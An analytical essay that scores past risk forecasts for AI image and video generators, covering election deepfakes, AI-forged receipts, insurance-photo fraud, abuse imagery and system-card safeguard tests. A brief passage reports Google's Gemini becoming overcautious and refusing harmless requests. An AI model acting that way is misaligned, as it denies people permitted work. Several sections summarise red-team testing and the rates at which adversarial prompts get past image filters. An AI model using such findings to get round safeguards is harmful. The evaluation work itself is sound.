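Some experts think the warning helped to prevent the harm. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* quotes a researcher, Schiff, who credits attention from officials, campaigners and the public. Meta made political advertisers disclose their use of AI, and TikTok began to label some generated content automatically. OpenAI removed politicians' names from prompts, which must also have stopped many fakes.

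Safeguards at a few companies can't explain why there was no flood of political fakes in 2024. Midjourney kept producing pictures of candidates, StarryAI refused nothing, and Stability AI refused almost nothing until the last two weeks. People were already using unfiltered open models for sexual abuse on a large scale, so a lack of suitable tools was not the main obstacle. People evidently had less use for political fakes than for sexual ones. Platform rules and the threat of prosecution may still have discouraged some people from posting fakes they could easily make.

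Others see the damage as a general loss of trust. OpenAI's researchers had predicted in 2022 that people would also mistake real photographs for generated ones. Politicians can exploit such doubts by dismissing real but embarrassing recordings as fakes, an advantage scholars call the liar's dividend. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts were worried about this before the midterms. In the NPR report that Michigan Public carried, one interviewee described a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" in 2024, in which people "just started to give up".

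The worry that generated images erode trust is reasonable, and chatbots are bad at identifying fakes. When the Brennan Center asked chatbots whether the fakes from its tests were authentic, most got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves. However, the evidence for a wider decline in trust consists mostly of experts' impressions. If trust has fallen, the warnings may be partly responsible. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could reduce people's trust in democracy. To measure the effect of the images, researchers would need to compare how often people reject genuine photographs now with how often they did before 2022.

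Another reply is that the studies examined the wrong harm. Someone who circulates a fake nude of a woman running for office may humiliate her or drive her out of politics without misleading any voters. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call nonconsensual images a real danger but set them aside because their subject was political misinformation, so their reassuring conclusion doesn't cover this kind of attack. But such attacks don't vindicate the warning about disinformation either, since OpenAI had listed sexual images and harassment separately.

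The last defence of the warning is that it was early rather than wrong. The growth in AI advertising between 2024 and 2026 gives this some support, and people can now use the tools to forge documents that the tools could not produce in 2023. But Kapoor and Narayanan point to similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019, the American election of 2020, and LLaMA, the language model Meta released in 2023. The defence is worth little without a deadline, because a forecaster who moves the date after every election can never be shown to be wrong.

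### False alarm, wrong date or unresolved?

OpenAI's 2022 warning was right about the kind of harm, since people did make deceptive pictures of politicians. This is only weak evidence of skill at prediction, because doctored photographs had been a concern for more than a century. A bill introduced in the United States in 1912 would have made it a crime to edit someone's picture without consent.

The warning does worse on the other tests. OpenAI expected the public to be the victim, which is true of any disinformation, but did not identify the candidates who would appear in the fakes. It described the method as realistic new or edited images, which was correct but incomplete, because cheap fakes remained far more common in 2024. It did not foresee that by 2026 the most visible users would be established party organisations with large advertising budgets. OpenAI gave no scale or date, so the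 warning can't count as a false alarm or as a prediction with the wrong date.

The version of this prediction that spread before the 2024 elections was bolder, because it implied that deceptive images would be widespread that year. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as "the most severe short-term risk the world faces". The prediction did not come true in 2024. People did use the models to make some deceptive images, but researchers found fewer than expected and no clear effect on any election result.

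The forecast was at best partly right, even ignoring its timing. AI-generated political content became common in the United States in 2026, but much of what researchers counted was advertising from identifiable groups rather than anonymous false evidence. Missing labels make it hard to judge how many viewers those ads deceived. It is still unclear whether generated images have shifted small numbers of votes or made people doubt genuine photographs.

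Kapoor and Narayanan made the better forecast. When Meta released LLaMA in 2023, they predicted that no tidal wave of misinformation would follow, and they soon offered the testable explanation that distribution was the bottleneck. Their review of the 2024 cases was a test of their own prediction, but the other counts from that year agree with them. The Iranian articles are a partial exception, because the operatives got legitimate outlets to distribute them.

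## Which misuses were missed, and which warnings came to little?

People have also used image generators to fake receipts, doctor photographs for insurance claims and invent shopkeepers for misleading online stores. OpenAI's six headings in 2022 did not include fraud, although its warning about deceptive and harmful content was broad enough to cover almost any deception. By 2023, researchers had compiled a much longer list.

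### A list of 22 risks

*Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) reviews the academic literature and sorts the risks into 22 types. For each type, it lists the groups the risk could affect and the kind of harm, such as financial loss. It also records whether earlier researchers had "anticipated" or "observed" the risk.

The typology uses "observed" in an unusual sense, for any risk that researchers had investigated empirically, even if nobody outside a laboratory had suffered from it. For example, it lists sexualised images of children as observed because of a study in which more than 30% of the images a Stable Diffusion model produced for some prompts about girls were sexualised. By then, this risk had also been observed in the ordinary sense, because the BBC had found people trading AI-generated abuse images.

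Counting the entries in the typology gives this result:

| | Observed | Not observed |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | 9 | 3 |
| Not anticipated | 6 | 4 |

Six of the 15 observed risks are not marked as anticipated, but OpenAI had listed one of them, copyright infringement, as a risk in April 2022. An empty "anticipated" column therefore doesn't prove that nobody predicted the risk. The four risks marked as neither anticipated nor observed include bias against users' dialects and harm to the workers who check images before a release. Bird and colleagues added these because they thought other researchers had neglected them.

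Fraud and scams are among the three risks that researchers had anticipated but not yet observed. The typology covered identity theft and convincing pictures for phishing emails, but it gave employers no particular reason to expect staff to submit fake lunch receipts.

### Forged documents and receipts

DALL-E 3 was better than DALL-E 2 at putting legible words in pictures, so OpenAI's red team tried to make fake official documents with it in 2023. The testers found that it had limited ability to make convincing ones and that other software was still more effective. The launch version refused to draw a Missouri birth certificate for an invented person.

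The best later evidence concerns receipts, which are easier to forge than birth certificates because they have no seals and no standard design. AppZen, which makes software that checks employees' expense claims, has tracked how many of the fake documents it flags were made with AI. *Expenses fraud* (2025), from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, reports AppZen's figures for 2024 and September 2025, and PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) gives the other figures.

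| Period | AI-generated share of fake documents |
|---|---|
| 2024 | None |
| March 2025 | 0% |
| September 2025 | About 14% |
| Mid-May 2026 | 70.8% |

According to ICAEW, the Financial Times linked the rise to GPT-4o's launch in 2024. The timing fits better with March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into that model, because AppZen was still finding no AI-generated receipts that month.

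The sums are small. The figure for May 2026 is based on 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, who claimed $148,143 in total, or about $850 per company. AI-generated receipts averaged roughly $100, and fakes made from templates averaged $182. If both averages come from the same batch of documents, AI accounted for about 57% of the money claimed with fake receipts, rather than 71%. The headline's term "expense fraud" is also too broad, because employees can cheat with genuine receipts, such as one for a family dinner.

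A rising share does not show that fraud has increased, either, since some people may have switched from templates to AI. According to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's technology chief said fakes were still an extremely small percentage of all receipts. He also said a small percentage of employees were responsible for most of them and kept the amounts low enough for companies to approve automatically.

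A survey for Emburse, another expense software company, suggests a far bigger problem. Four in ten American employees said they had used AI to make a fake receipt. About 19% had invented a purchase, 15% had inflated a real one and 6% had recreated a receipt they had lost. (These add up to 40%, so they must be shares of everyone surveyed, though PYMNTS presents them as shares of those who had faked a receipt.) At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have about 400 who had done it at least once, whereas AppZen caught an average of four per affected company. Either AppZen misses nearly all the fakes or the survey greatly overstates how common they are. Both companies have a commercial interest in employers worrying about this.

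Another widely repeated figure comes from Ramp, a financial technology company whose own AI tool flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days. The invoices may have been ordinary forgeries, so the figure does not measure AI-generated fakes.

But AI has made forgery easier. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, Chee, a fraud investigator, said that people no longer need to know Photoshop to doctor a receipt. A free website can produce a receipt with any vendor and amount, and a mainstream AI service such as Google's Gemini can then edit the picture. OpenAI's testers had asked whether DALL-E 3 could outdo other software, but a forger can use an image generator together with other software.

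The 2023 finding was therefore probably right about DALL-E 3 but later went out of date. AppZen found no AI-generated receipts 17 months after OpenAI published the finding, but found a substantial share six months after that. OpenAI should have said which improvement would overturn the finding, and clear, accurate small text in images was an obvious candidate. A finance department relying on the finding would have needed that information to know when to check again.

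### Photographs as proof of damage

Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, points out that businesses now accept pictures of things in place of the things themselves. Receipts are one example. Banks also take photographs of cheques, insurers pay for damage they have seen only in a photograph, and people prove their identity with a picture of a passport. This explains why forged identity papers could be valuable, but not how often anyone has used AI to make them.

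Aviva (2026), a large British insurer, reported a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance. It detected £233 million of suspected claims fraud in 2025, but that total covers every method and is the first to include Direct Line, a rival Aviva bought that year. Much of the fraud Aviva describes involves exaggerating repair bills, hire costs and injuries, which can be done without a fake photograph.

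In *The White Lie Effect* (2026), the insurer Admiral reports that it detected £86.8 million of fraud in 2025, 71% more than in 2024. It attributes the rise to more exaggeration by customers and to its own better detection. Admiral lists five recent examples of doctored evidence, and only one, in which a filter made a designer watch look damaged, definitely involved AI. In two of the others people used Photoshop, and in another they used pictures of broken luggage from the internet. Admiral called many of the altered images "amateurish".

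AI does help people fake photos for insurance claims, which used to take more skill. Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* describes a case in which someone copied a picture of a van from its owner's social media page, added an AI-generated crack to the bumper and claimed £1,000 for repairs.

More people may be tempted to fake evidence for insurance claims. In a survey by Verisk, which sells data to insurers, one in three consumers said they would consider digitally altering an image or document to strengthen a claim, and 55% of Generation Z said so (Verisk's *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* (2026)). But considering it is very different from doing it, and in Admiral's own survey, 13% of people admitted to having inflated a claim by any means.

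People have used similar tricks in everyday disputes. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) reported that a customer of a Los Angeles pizzeria sent a fake picture of a burnt pizza to get a refund. *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described an Airbnb host who allegedly used a generated picture of a flood to claim that amount from a guest. The pizzeria's owner spotted the fake, and Airbnb rejected the host's claim. Successful frauds of this kind rarely make the news, because the victims don't know about them.

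### Fake shops and pictures made for clicks

Some online sellers use generated images, videos and stories to pose as struggling family shops or individual craftspeople. Many of them sell low-quality imports at inflated prices, according to News Radio 1470's *Businesses Using AI To Trick Customers By Pretending To Be Struggling Shops* (2026). Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) warns that AI has made shopping scams harder than ever to spot. Dishonest sellers could always steal a photograph of a workshop, but a suspicious shopper could sometimes find the original with an image search, which is impossible when the picture is generated.

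This fits the "fraud and scams" that Bird and colleagues had listed as anticipated. News reports show that the practice exists, but they are poor evidence of how much money shoppers have lost, or how much of that loss is due to the pictures rather than to cheap advertising.

By early 2024, the owners of some Facebook pages were posting generated pictures in bulk to gain clicks and followers. The most famous showed Jesus made of shrimp. OpenAI's 2022 misuse categories did not include this, presumably because its safeguards checked one prompt or picture at a time, and a single picture of a shrimp Jesus breaks no rule. Any harm comes from the quantity, because the pictures crowd out other material and some viewers take them for real.

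Bird and colleagues came closer. They wrote in their typology that the models worked so fast that they could flood "information environments with generated content". They considered this risk under-explored by researchers, and noted that it did not depend on what any particular picture showed. They did not predict who would cause the flooding, or that the motive would often be money from clicks.

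### Harms that have not appeared

OpenAI's red team also tested whether DALL-E 3 could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by asking it for diagrams and visual instructions. The testers concluded that the risk was minimal because the model got the science wrong, refused some requests, and could not supply the materials and equipment a weapon requires. Its drawings of a chemical bomblet and of a molecule of tabun, a nerve agent, were inaccurate.

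Forecasters call this a correct negative, meaning that they judged an event unlikely and it did not occur. No publicly known weapons attack has depended on a picture from DALL-E 3. The finding is only weak evidence of forecasting skill, because such attacks are so rare that always predicting "no" would nearly always be right. It also shares some of the weakness of the finding about forged documents, because the testers' first reason could stop being true if better models draw accurate diagrams. The difficulty of obtaining materials, however, does not depend on picture quality.

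Bird and colleagues' warning that false images could disrupt markets and economies has so far come to little. In May 2023, a few months before they wrote it, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes before recovering. If "disruption" means more than a brief dip, the warning looks like a false alarm, but it had no date, so it could still come true.

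### When the correction does the harm

OpenAI's 2022 warning about bias was accurate. By default, DALL-E 3 still tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. But developers who acted on such warnings caused new problems.

After OpenAI made DALL-E 2's pictures of people more diverse in July 2022, outside researchers noticed that the service seemed to add words such as "black" and "female" to users' prompts without telling them, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI disclosed the method with DALL-E 3. When a prompt didn't specify a person's appearance, ChatGPT added details such as ethnicity before sending the prompt to the image generator.

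Automatic changes to prompts sometimes went wrong in testing. In one example from OpenAI, the system added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a request for tiny potato kings in a majestic palace. In another, describing an elderly gentleman as Japanese also changed the park behind him. OpenAI warned that such changes could alter a prompt's meaning and might carry biases of their own.

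OpenAI compared several ways of rewriting prompts. Better instructions to ChatGPT raised the score on its test from 60.8 to 64.0, and having a second language model revise the result raised it to 77.1. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI knowingly launched with the less reliable correction, the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience.

Google made a much more visible mistake less than five months later. In February 2024 it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, after users posted historically inaccurate results such as Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where this was wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

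A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 does not mention race, so a simple rule would treat his appearance as unspecified, even though the date and the army make it fairly clear. Google could have learned of this kind of error from OpenAI's system card. The episode shows that a developer who acts on a correct warning should test the fix as carefully as the original problem. It is not a good argument for ignoring bias, since uncorrected models misrepresent people every day without making the news.

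### The count

The table scores each item against the assessment named beside it. A miss means that OpenAI's 2022 headings did not include the harm.

| Item | Assessment | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased pictures of people | OpenAI warned of them in 2022 | DALL-E 3 drew mostly white, young people by default | Hit |
| Fraud and scams in general | Bird and colleagues listed them in 2023 | Fake receipts, insurance photographs and shops | Hit, but a broad one |
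| Side effects of correcting bias | OpenAI described them in October 2023 | Google's pause in February 2024 | Hit |
| Fake receipts | No heading in 2022 | AppZen flagged 1,471, worth $148,143 | Miss |
| Doctored insurance photographs | No heading in 2022 | Insurers report more of them but give no AI share | Miss, size unknown |
| Images for fake shops | No heading in 2022 | News reports | Miss, size unknown |
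| Pictures posted for clicks | No heading in 2022 | Facebook pages in 2024 | Miss, harm hard to measure |
| Disrupted financial markets | Bird and colleagues warned of this in 2023 | One brief dip, before the warning | False alarm so far |
| Forged official documents | Testers found limited ability in 2023 | No AI-generated receipts flagged in March 2025, many by May 2026 | Correct negative, now out of date |
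| Weapons diagrams | Testers found minimal risk in 2023 | No publicly known attack | Correct negative |
| Forged identity papers | Testers found limited ability in 2023 | Better tools, but no good count of actual use | Unresolved |

This gives three hits, four misses, one false alarm, two correct negatives and one unresolved case, but the totals depend heavily on how the items are divided. Treating receipts, insurance photographs and fake shops as a single item called fraud would reduce the misses from four to two. A generous reader could also remove those two by counting OpenAI's broad warning about harmful content as a prediction of everything in the table. Splitting the weapons finding into the four kinds of weapon would turn one correct negative into four. Adding copyright would produce another hit, because by 2023 researchers had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce pictures from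 its training data.

The table's selection of cases also favours misses. It includes fake receipts because they became news, but omits the many possible harms that nobody predicted and that never happened.

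## Have later risk assessments predicted better?

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, it warned that the model's greater realism "could, absent safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes". It repeated the sentence almost word for word when it released Images 2.5 that September. In 2022 it had given a similar warning about what people could do with DALL-E 2 without sufficient guardrails. OpenAI's tests changed a great deal in those four years, but it still framed its predictions as what could happen without safeguards.

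### What OpenAI tests now

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator that the company built into ChatGPT in March 2025. The new model was better than DALL-E 3 at altering uploaded pictures, imitating photographs and following detailed instructions, including requests for legible text. OpenAI worried mainly that users would alter photographs to harm the people shown in them, or would obtain diagrams for making weapons.

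OpenAI tested the safeguards in three ways. It built an automatic test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards, and the system avoided unsafe output in 97.1% of these cases. It also did so in 97.5% of machine-written conversations and 93.2% of prompts meant to resemble real use.

OpenAI wanted the realistic prompts to represent what people actually send, but it picked examples from its safety categories and did not publish how much of its traffic falls into them. The last figure, about one in 15, is therefore not a forecast of how often ordinary requests would produce an unsafe image.

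OpenAI later loosened some of its rules. DALL-E 3's safeguards were meant to block images of all public figures, whereas GPT-4o would draw adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political pictures. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* quotes Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behavior at the company, as saying that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation* called the new policy on public figures much more permissive than DALL-E's.

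Other rules became stricter. OpenAI refused requests for images in the style of living artists and did not let users edit photographs of children. To enforce the rule on children, it built a classifier and tested it on almost 4,000 images. The classifier recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled that way were something else. OpenAI had tuned it to accept more of these false alarms so that it would miss fewer children.

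OpenAI recognised that legible text in generated images brought new risks, but it published no test of whether its image generator could forge receipts or documents. The omission is surprising because its red team had tried to forge official documents with DALL-E 3 in 2023. Within six months of release, AppZen was catching AI-generated receipts.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the combined safeguards, for which the company wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The model produced such images for 685 of the prompts (22.0%). The prompt filter and image checks together caught 658 of these, leaving 27, or 0.9% of all prompts.

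The model also has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons about a request before drawing. In this mode it broke the rules only 6.7% of the time, but the safeguards missed 12.5% of those violations, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. The final violation rate, 0.8%, was therefore almost the same as in standard mode. Perhaps the remaining violations were subtler and harder for the filters to recognise.

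OpenAI also asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A few were accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI responded by treating the model as highly capable in biology and adding a filter for such images. In 2023, its testers had considered the weapons risk from DALL-E 3 minimal, partly because its scientific images were inaccurate. Two and a half years later, OpenAI tested again and found that this reason no longer held. Such retesting improves risk assessment, although it involves no forecast.

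OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares two new versions, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Unsafe images got past the safeguards on 1.09% of prompts for Sunburst, 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically significant. The figure for Images 2.0 is nearly double the 0.9% in its own system card, so the rate depends heavily on the test as well as the model.

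The results for particular subjects are even less certain. For sexual content, the rate fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst. Those percentages would fit a test of 193 prompts in which the number of unsafe images fell from four to one. For extremism, both new versions had a rate of 0%, but the percentages would fit a test of only 39 prompts.

| | GPT-4o images | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 |
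|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Prompts | Written by testers and a machine, plus realistic ones | 3,112 adversarial | Adversarial, total not given |
| Unsafe results after safeguards | 2.5% to 6.8% | 0.8% to 0.9% | 1.1% to 1.4% |
| Notable change | Allows adult public figures | Adds a biology filter | Keeps the biology filter, adds tests of cyber skills |
| Expected rate of misuse | None | None | None |

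### Why a failure rate is not a forecast

These percentages describe how often the safeguards fail when someone asks for a forbidden image. To predict how many such images people will obtain, a forecaster also needs to know how often they ask:

unsafe images shown = requests × share seeking forbidden images × failure rate

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and has Sunburst's failure rate of 1.09%. If one request in 1,000 seeks a forbidden image, users will see about 109 unsafe images a day. If one in 50 does, they will see about 2,180. Persistent users would raise the number further.

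OpenAI warned in both 2026 cards that the test prompts do not represent its traffic. The warning is fair, but it means that no later count of misuse could show the published rates to be wrong. OpenAI also reported that it monitors the service after release and has evaluated how harm occurs in practice, so it may have the data to make a forecast and check it.

OpenAI has come closest to doing so with models that write text. The simulation study by Williams and colleagues contains numerical forecasts that the company later checked. The system cards for GPT-4o's images, Images 2.0, Images 2.5 and Sora 2 contain nothing comparable.

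### Sora 2 before and after launch

When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it identified misleading videos and the use of people's likeness without consent as new risks. Besides adding filters, it stopped users from generating public figures from a written prompt or altering an existing video. The system was also meant to block real people unless they had agreed to appear through a feature called cameo.

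OpenAI tested Sora's filters by running thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that tries to fulfil every request, then checking whether the filters would stop the resulting videos. They stopped 98.4% of the sexual videos that used someone's likeness and 95.1% of the violent videos. These results again measure the filters and do not predict how often users would try to make such videos.

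OpenAI had anticipated that people's likenesses could be misused, but it had not published a warning about videos of dead people. Its consent rules were designed for living people, who could decide whether to join the cameo feature. Within three weeks of the launch, users had made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI had stopped Sora from depicting him after his estate asked it to.

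The restrictions also changed. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* announced that people could now make videos from photographs of family and friends if they confirmed that everyone shown had consented. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates the announcement to 23 March 2026, less than six months after the launch. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner can easily lie about consent, so the protection depends mainly on the filters, which OpenAI made especially strict for these videos.

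OpenAI had warned at launch that its safeguards might change, and it had relaxed a similar limit on DALL-E 2 within six months. A forecaster in September 2025 could have used the DALL-E 2 precedent to predict that Sora's limit on photographs would be temporary, and could have assessed Sora both as it would launch and as it would be once the limit was relaxed.

### Video models that anyone can download

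Open video generators are a good test of whether developers had learned from Stable Diffusion. By the time they became popular, researchers had documented how people turned an open image model into a tool for sexual abuse. Kamachee and colleagues examined whether the same was happening with video generators.

On 8 October 2025, the researchers searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators released since 2024 and downloaded more than 10,000 times in the previous month. They found ten families of models. To find places where they could count mentions of each family, they explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups. They chose Civitai, an archive of Civitai's models, and six Reddit forums, including three devoted to sexual AI content and three ordinary ones.

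They searched each forum for the models' names and counted the hits. The next table gives each model family's share of all hits.

| Model family | Ordinary forums | Sexual forums |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% |
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| The other six | 40.7% | 7.9% |

Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Stable Video Diffusion, from Stability AI, together accounted for 86% of the hits on the sexual forums. Wan's share of hits was about two and a half times as large on those forums as on the ordinary ones. Kamachee and colleagues concluded that a few open models supply most sexual AI video, as had happened with images.

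Search hits are only a proxy for abuse. One person may mention a model in many posts, and another may use it every day without mentioning it. Some of the search terms, such as "cosmos" and "mochi", are also ordinary words. More importantly, sexual videos may show invented people or adults who have consented. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers did not look for nonconsensual videos. They assumed that a model popular for sexual content in general would also be popular for abuse.

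The contrast was also much weaker on Civitai. Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos there, but also for 91% of the others, so people mostly seem to have chosen it because it was popular for all kinds of video. LTX-Video was rare on the sexual Reddit forums but overrepresented among sexual models on Civitai and its archive. The study is good evidence that a few models dominate, but weaker evidence that people choose models for their lack of safeguards.

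### Was the misuse foreseeable?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who release capable video models without effective safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to harm. They support this with research on safeguards and the history of Stable Diffusion, rather than with forecasts made before the video models came out. They published the study in December 2025, when people were already using the models for sexual content, so it doesn't show that anyone had predicted which models people would misuse, or how much.

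The history makes the argument plausible. In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on data filtered to remove adult content. Users complained that it was poor at drawing nudity. Kamachee and colleagues found 186 models on Civitai that were tagged as sexual and built on version 2, compared with 37,075 built on version 1. They found 19,015 built on the later SDXL, for which Stability AI published no details about sexual content in the training data.

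Much of this difference arose because people built few models of any kind on version 2. Version 2 had 20 sexual models for every 100 others, compared with 49 for version 1. That ratio fell by a factor of about 2.5, while the number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200. The filter may have caused both declines, because people who wanted sexual images had less reason to adopt version 2, but version 2's other weaknesses also drove users away.

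A developer in 2024 therefore had good reason to expect sexual misuse of an unfiltered open video model. It was harder to predict whether filtering would prevent that misuse. Alibaba reported that it had filtered all of Wan's training data for inappropriate content, but gave no details. Wan still became one of the most popular models for sexual video.

Few of the ten developers published enough for outsiders to judge what they had expected. Only Nvidia's technical report, on Cosmos, described tests for sexual content. None of the developers reported testing how its model behaved after being fine-tuned on harmful material, although people had adapted Stable Diffusion this way. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten and received one short reply.

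Their data also show how hard it is to predict misuse from past use. In November 2025, they found that Grok Imagine's share of hits was lower on the sexual forums than on the ordinary ones. Within weeks, Grok was at the centre of a much larger scandal because xAI had let people use it to edit photographs on X.

### How fast did abuse videos increase?

The IWF first encountered AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in early 2024. The first examples replaced an adult's face in existing pornography with that of a known child victim. Soon afterwards, analysts found a video generated entirely with AI. It was choppy, but they took it as a warning about where the technology was heading.

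IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports a 26,362% rise in AI-generated child sexual abuse videos between 2024 and 2025, from 13 to an early count of 3,440. The charity revised the 2025 count to 3,443 in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. If analysts had found 26 videos in 2024, the percentage would have been about half as large.

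The IWF classed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it assessed. AI videos made up about 5% of the criminal videos it assessed in 2025. Since the combined total of AI images and videos rose only slightly, much of the increase in AI videos reflected a shift from still images to video.

Forecasts about these videos are as hard to check as the ones from 2022. The Christian Institute's *AI-made videos of child sex abuse rocket online* (2025) quotes Derek Ray-Hill, the IWF's interim chief executive, calling it "inevitable" that criminals would become able to make feature-length films. He gave no date. An offender whom IWF analysts quoted in March 2026 expected this to be possible "in a year or two", which gives a rough date for checking the forecast.

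### Methods that might predict better

Engineers have long used structured methods to find out how a car or an aircraft could fail. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied two of these methods to text-to-image products in *Beyond the ML Model*. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. They then examined how developers prepare training data and combine a model with its filters, and how artists use the result.

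One method, failure mode and effects analysis, starts with a list of everything a system has to do. For each function, analysts write down how it could fail, and then score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detecting the problem. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and the product gives a priority:

priority = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

For example, a prompt filter that misses sexual requests might get invented scores of 9 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which multiply to 270. A fault with scores of 5, 9 and 6 would also get 270, although it is less serious and more common. The result helps a team decide what to fix first, but it is not a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it.

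In the other method, system-theoretic process analysis, analysts list the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of the people and software that give instructions to each other, and ask what would happen if an instruction were wrong, late or missing. Rismani and colleagues found, for instance, that a responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, a delay that a test of the finished model would not reveal.

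With each method, the researchers found 22 possible problems with the training data alone. Some were well known, such as filters that let through sexual material, which makes nonconsensual images possible. Others were new to the researchers. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages could also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, so the model would serve those groups worse. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, which is little time for a large company.

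Rismani and colleagues called this a proof of concept and did not check their lists against later events. They chose artists as their users, and an analysis of artists at work would probably not reveal a nudification website run by strangers. The methods could still help with hosted services, because they make analysts consider who can upload a photograph and where the result appears, two choices that mattered a great deal on X.

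Another approach is to forecast from records of past incidents. The IWF's figures allow a small test of this. The charity found two AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. The second-half numbers are the yearly totals minus these. The last column shows what someone would have predicted by assuming the latest growth rate would continue.

| Period | Videos found | Forecast from previous growth |
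|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 2 | — |
| July to December 2024 | 11 | — |
| January to June 2025 | 1,286 | about 60 |
| July to December 2025 | 2,157 | about 150,000 |

The forecast would have been about 21 times too low for the first half of 2025 and about 70 times too high for the second. A more cautious forecaster would not have expected such extreme growth to last, but would have found little in the 2024 records to suggest the jump. Video generators improved greatly in this period, and a forecaster could not have learned from thirteen earlier cases what offenders would do with better generators.

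The method should work better when a misuse is already common and the tools change slowly. Even so, a forecast based on the rate at which the IWF found AI-generated still images in 2025 would have been 2,256 for the first half of 2026. According to Pandey, the IWF found 6,310, almost three times as many.

A panel of forecasters can consider facts not yet in the records, such as a planned product or an improvement in a model. Each member estimates the probability of a precisely worded event. The organisers average the estimates and score them once the outcome is known. There is good evidence for this approach in another field. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency funded a tournament in forecasting world events. The winning project, which Tetlock helped to lead, selected people with good forecasting records and combined their forecasts.

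The tournament's success is only indirect evidence that panels can predict the misuse of image generators. It had hundreds of questions with clear answers, while a developer may have only a few important questions about a launch, and much of the abuse stays hidden. Panels would do best on questions about events that an outside organisation already counts, such as whether the IWF will find more than 5,000 AI-generated abuse videos in a given year.

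A panel could also give separate probabilities for what a company will do and what its users will then do. For example, when campaigners warned in August 2025 about Grok's limit on uploaded photographs, forecasters could have estimated the chance that xAI would remove the limit within six months, and the chance that Grok would then produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of real people in a month. Anyone could have scored both estimates by early 2026.
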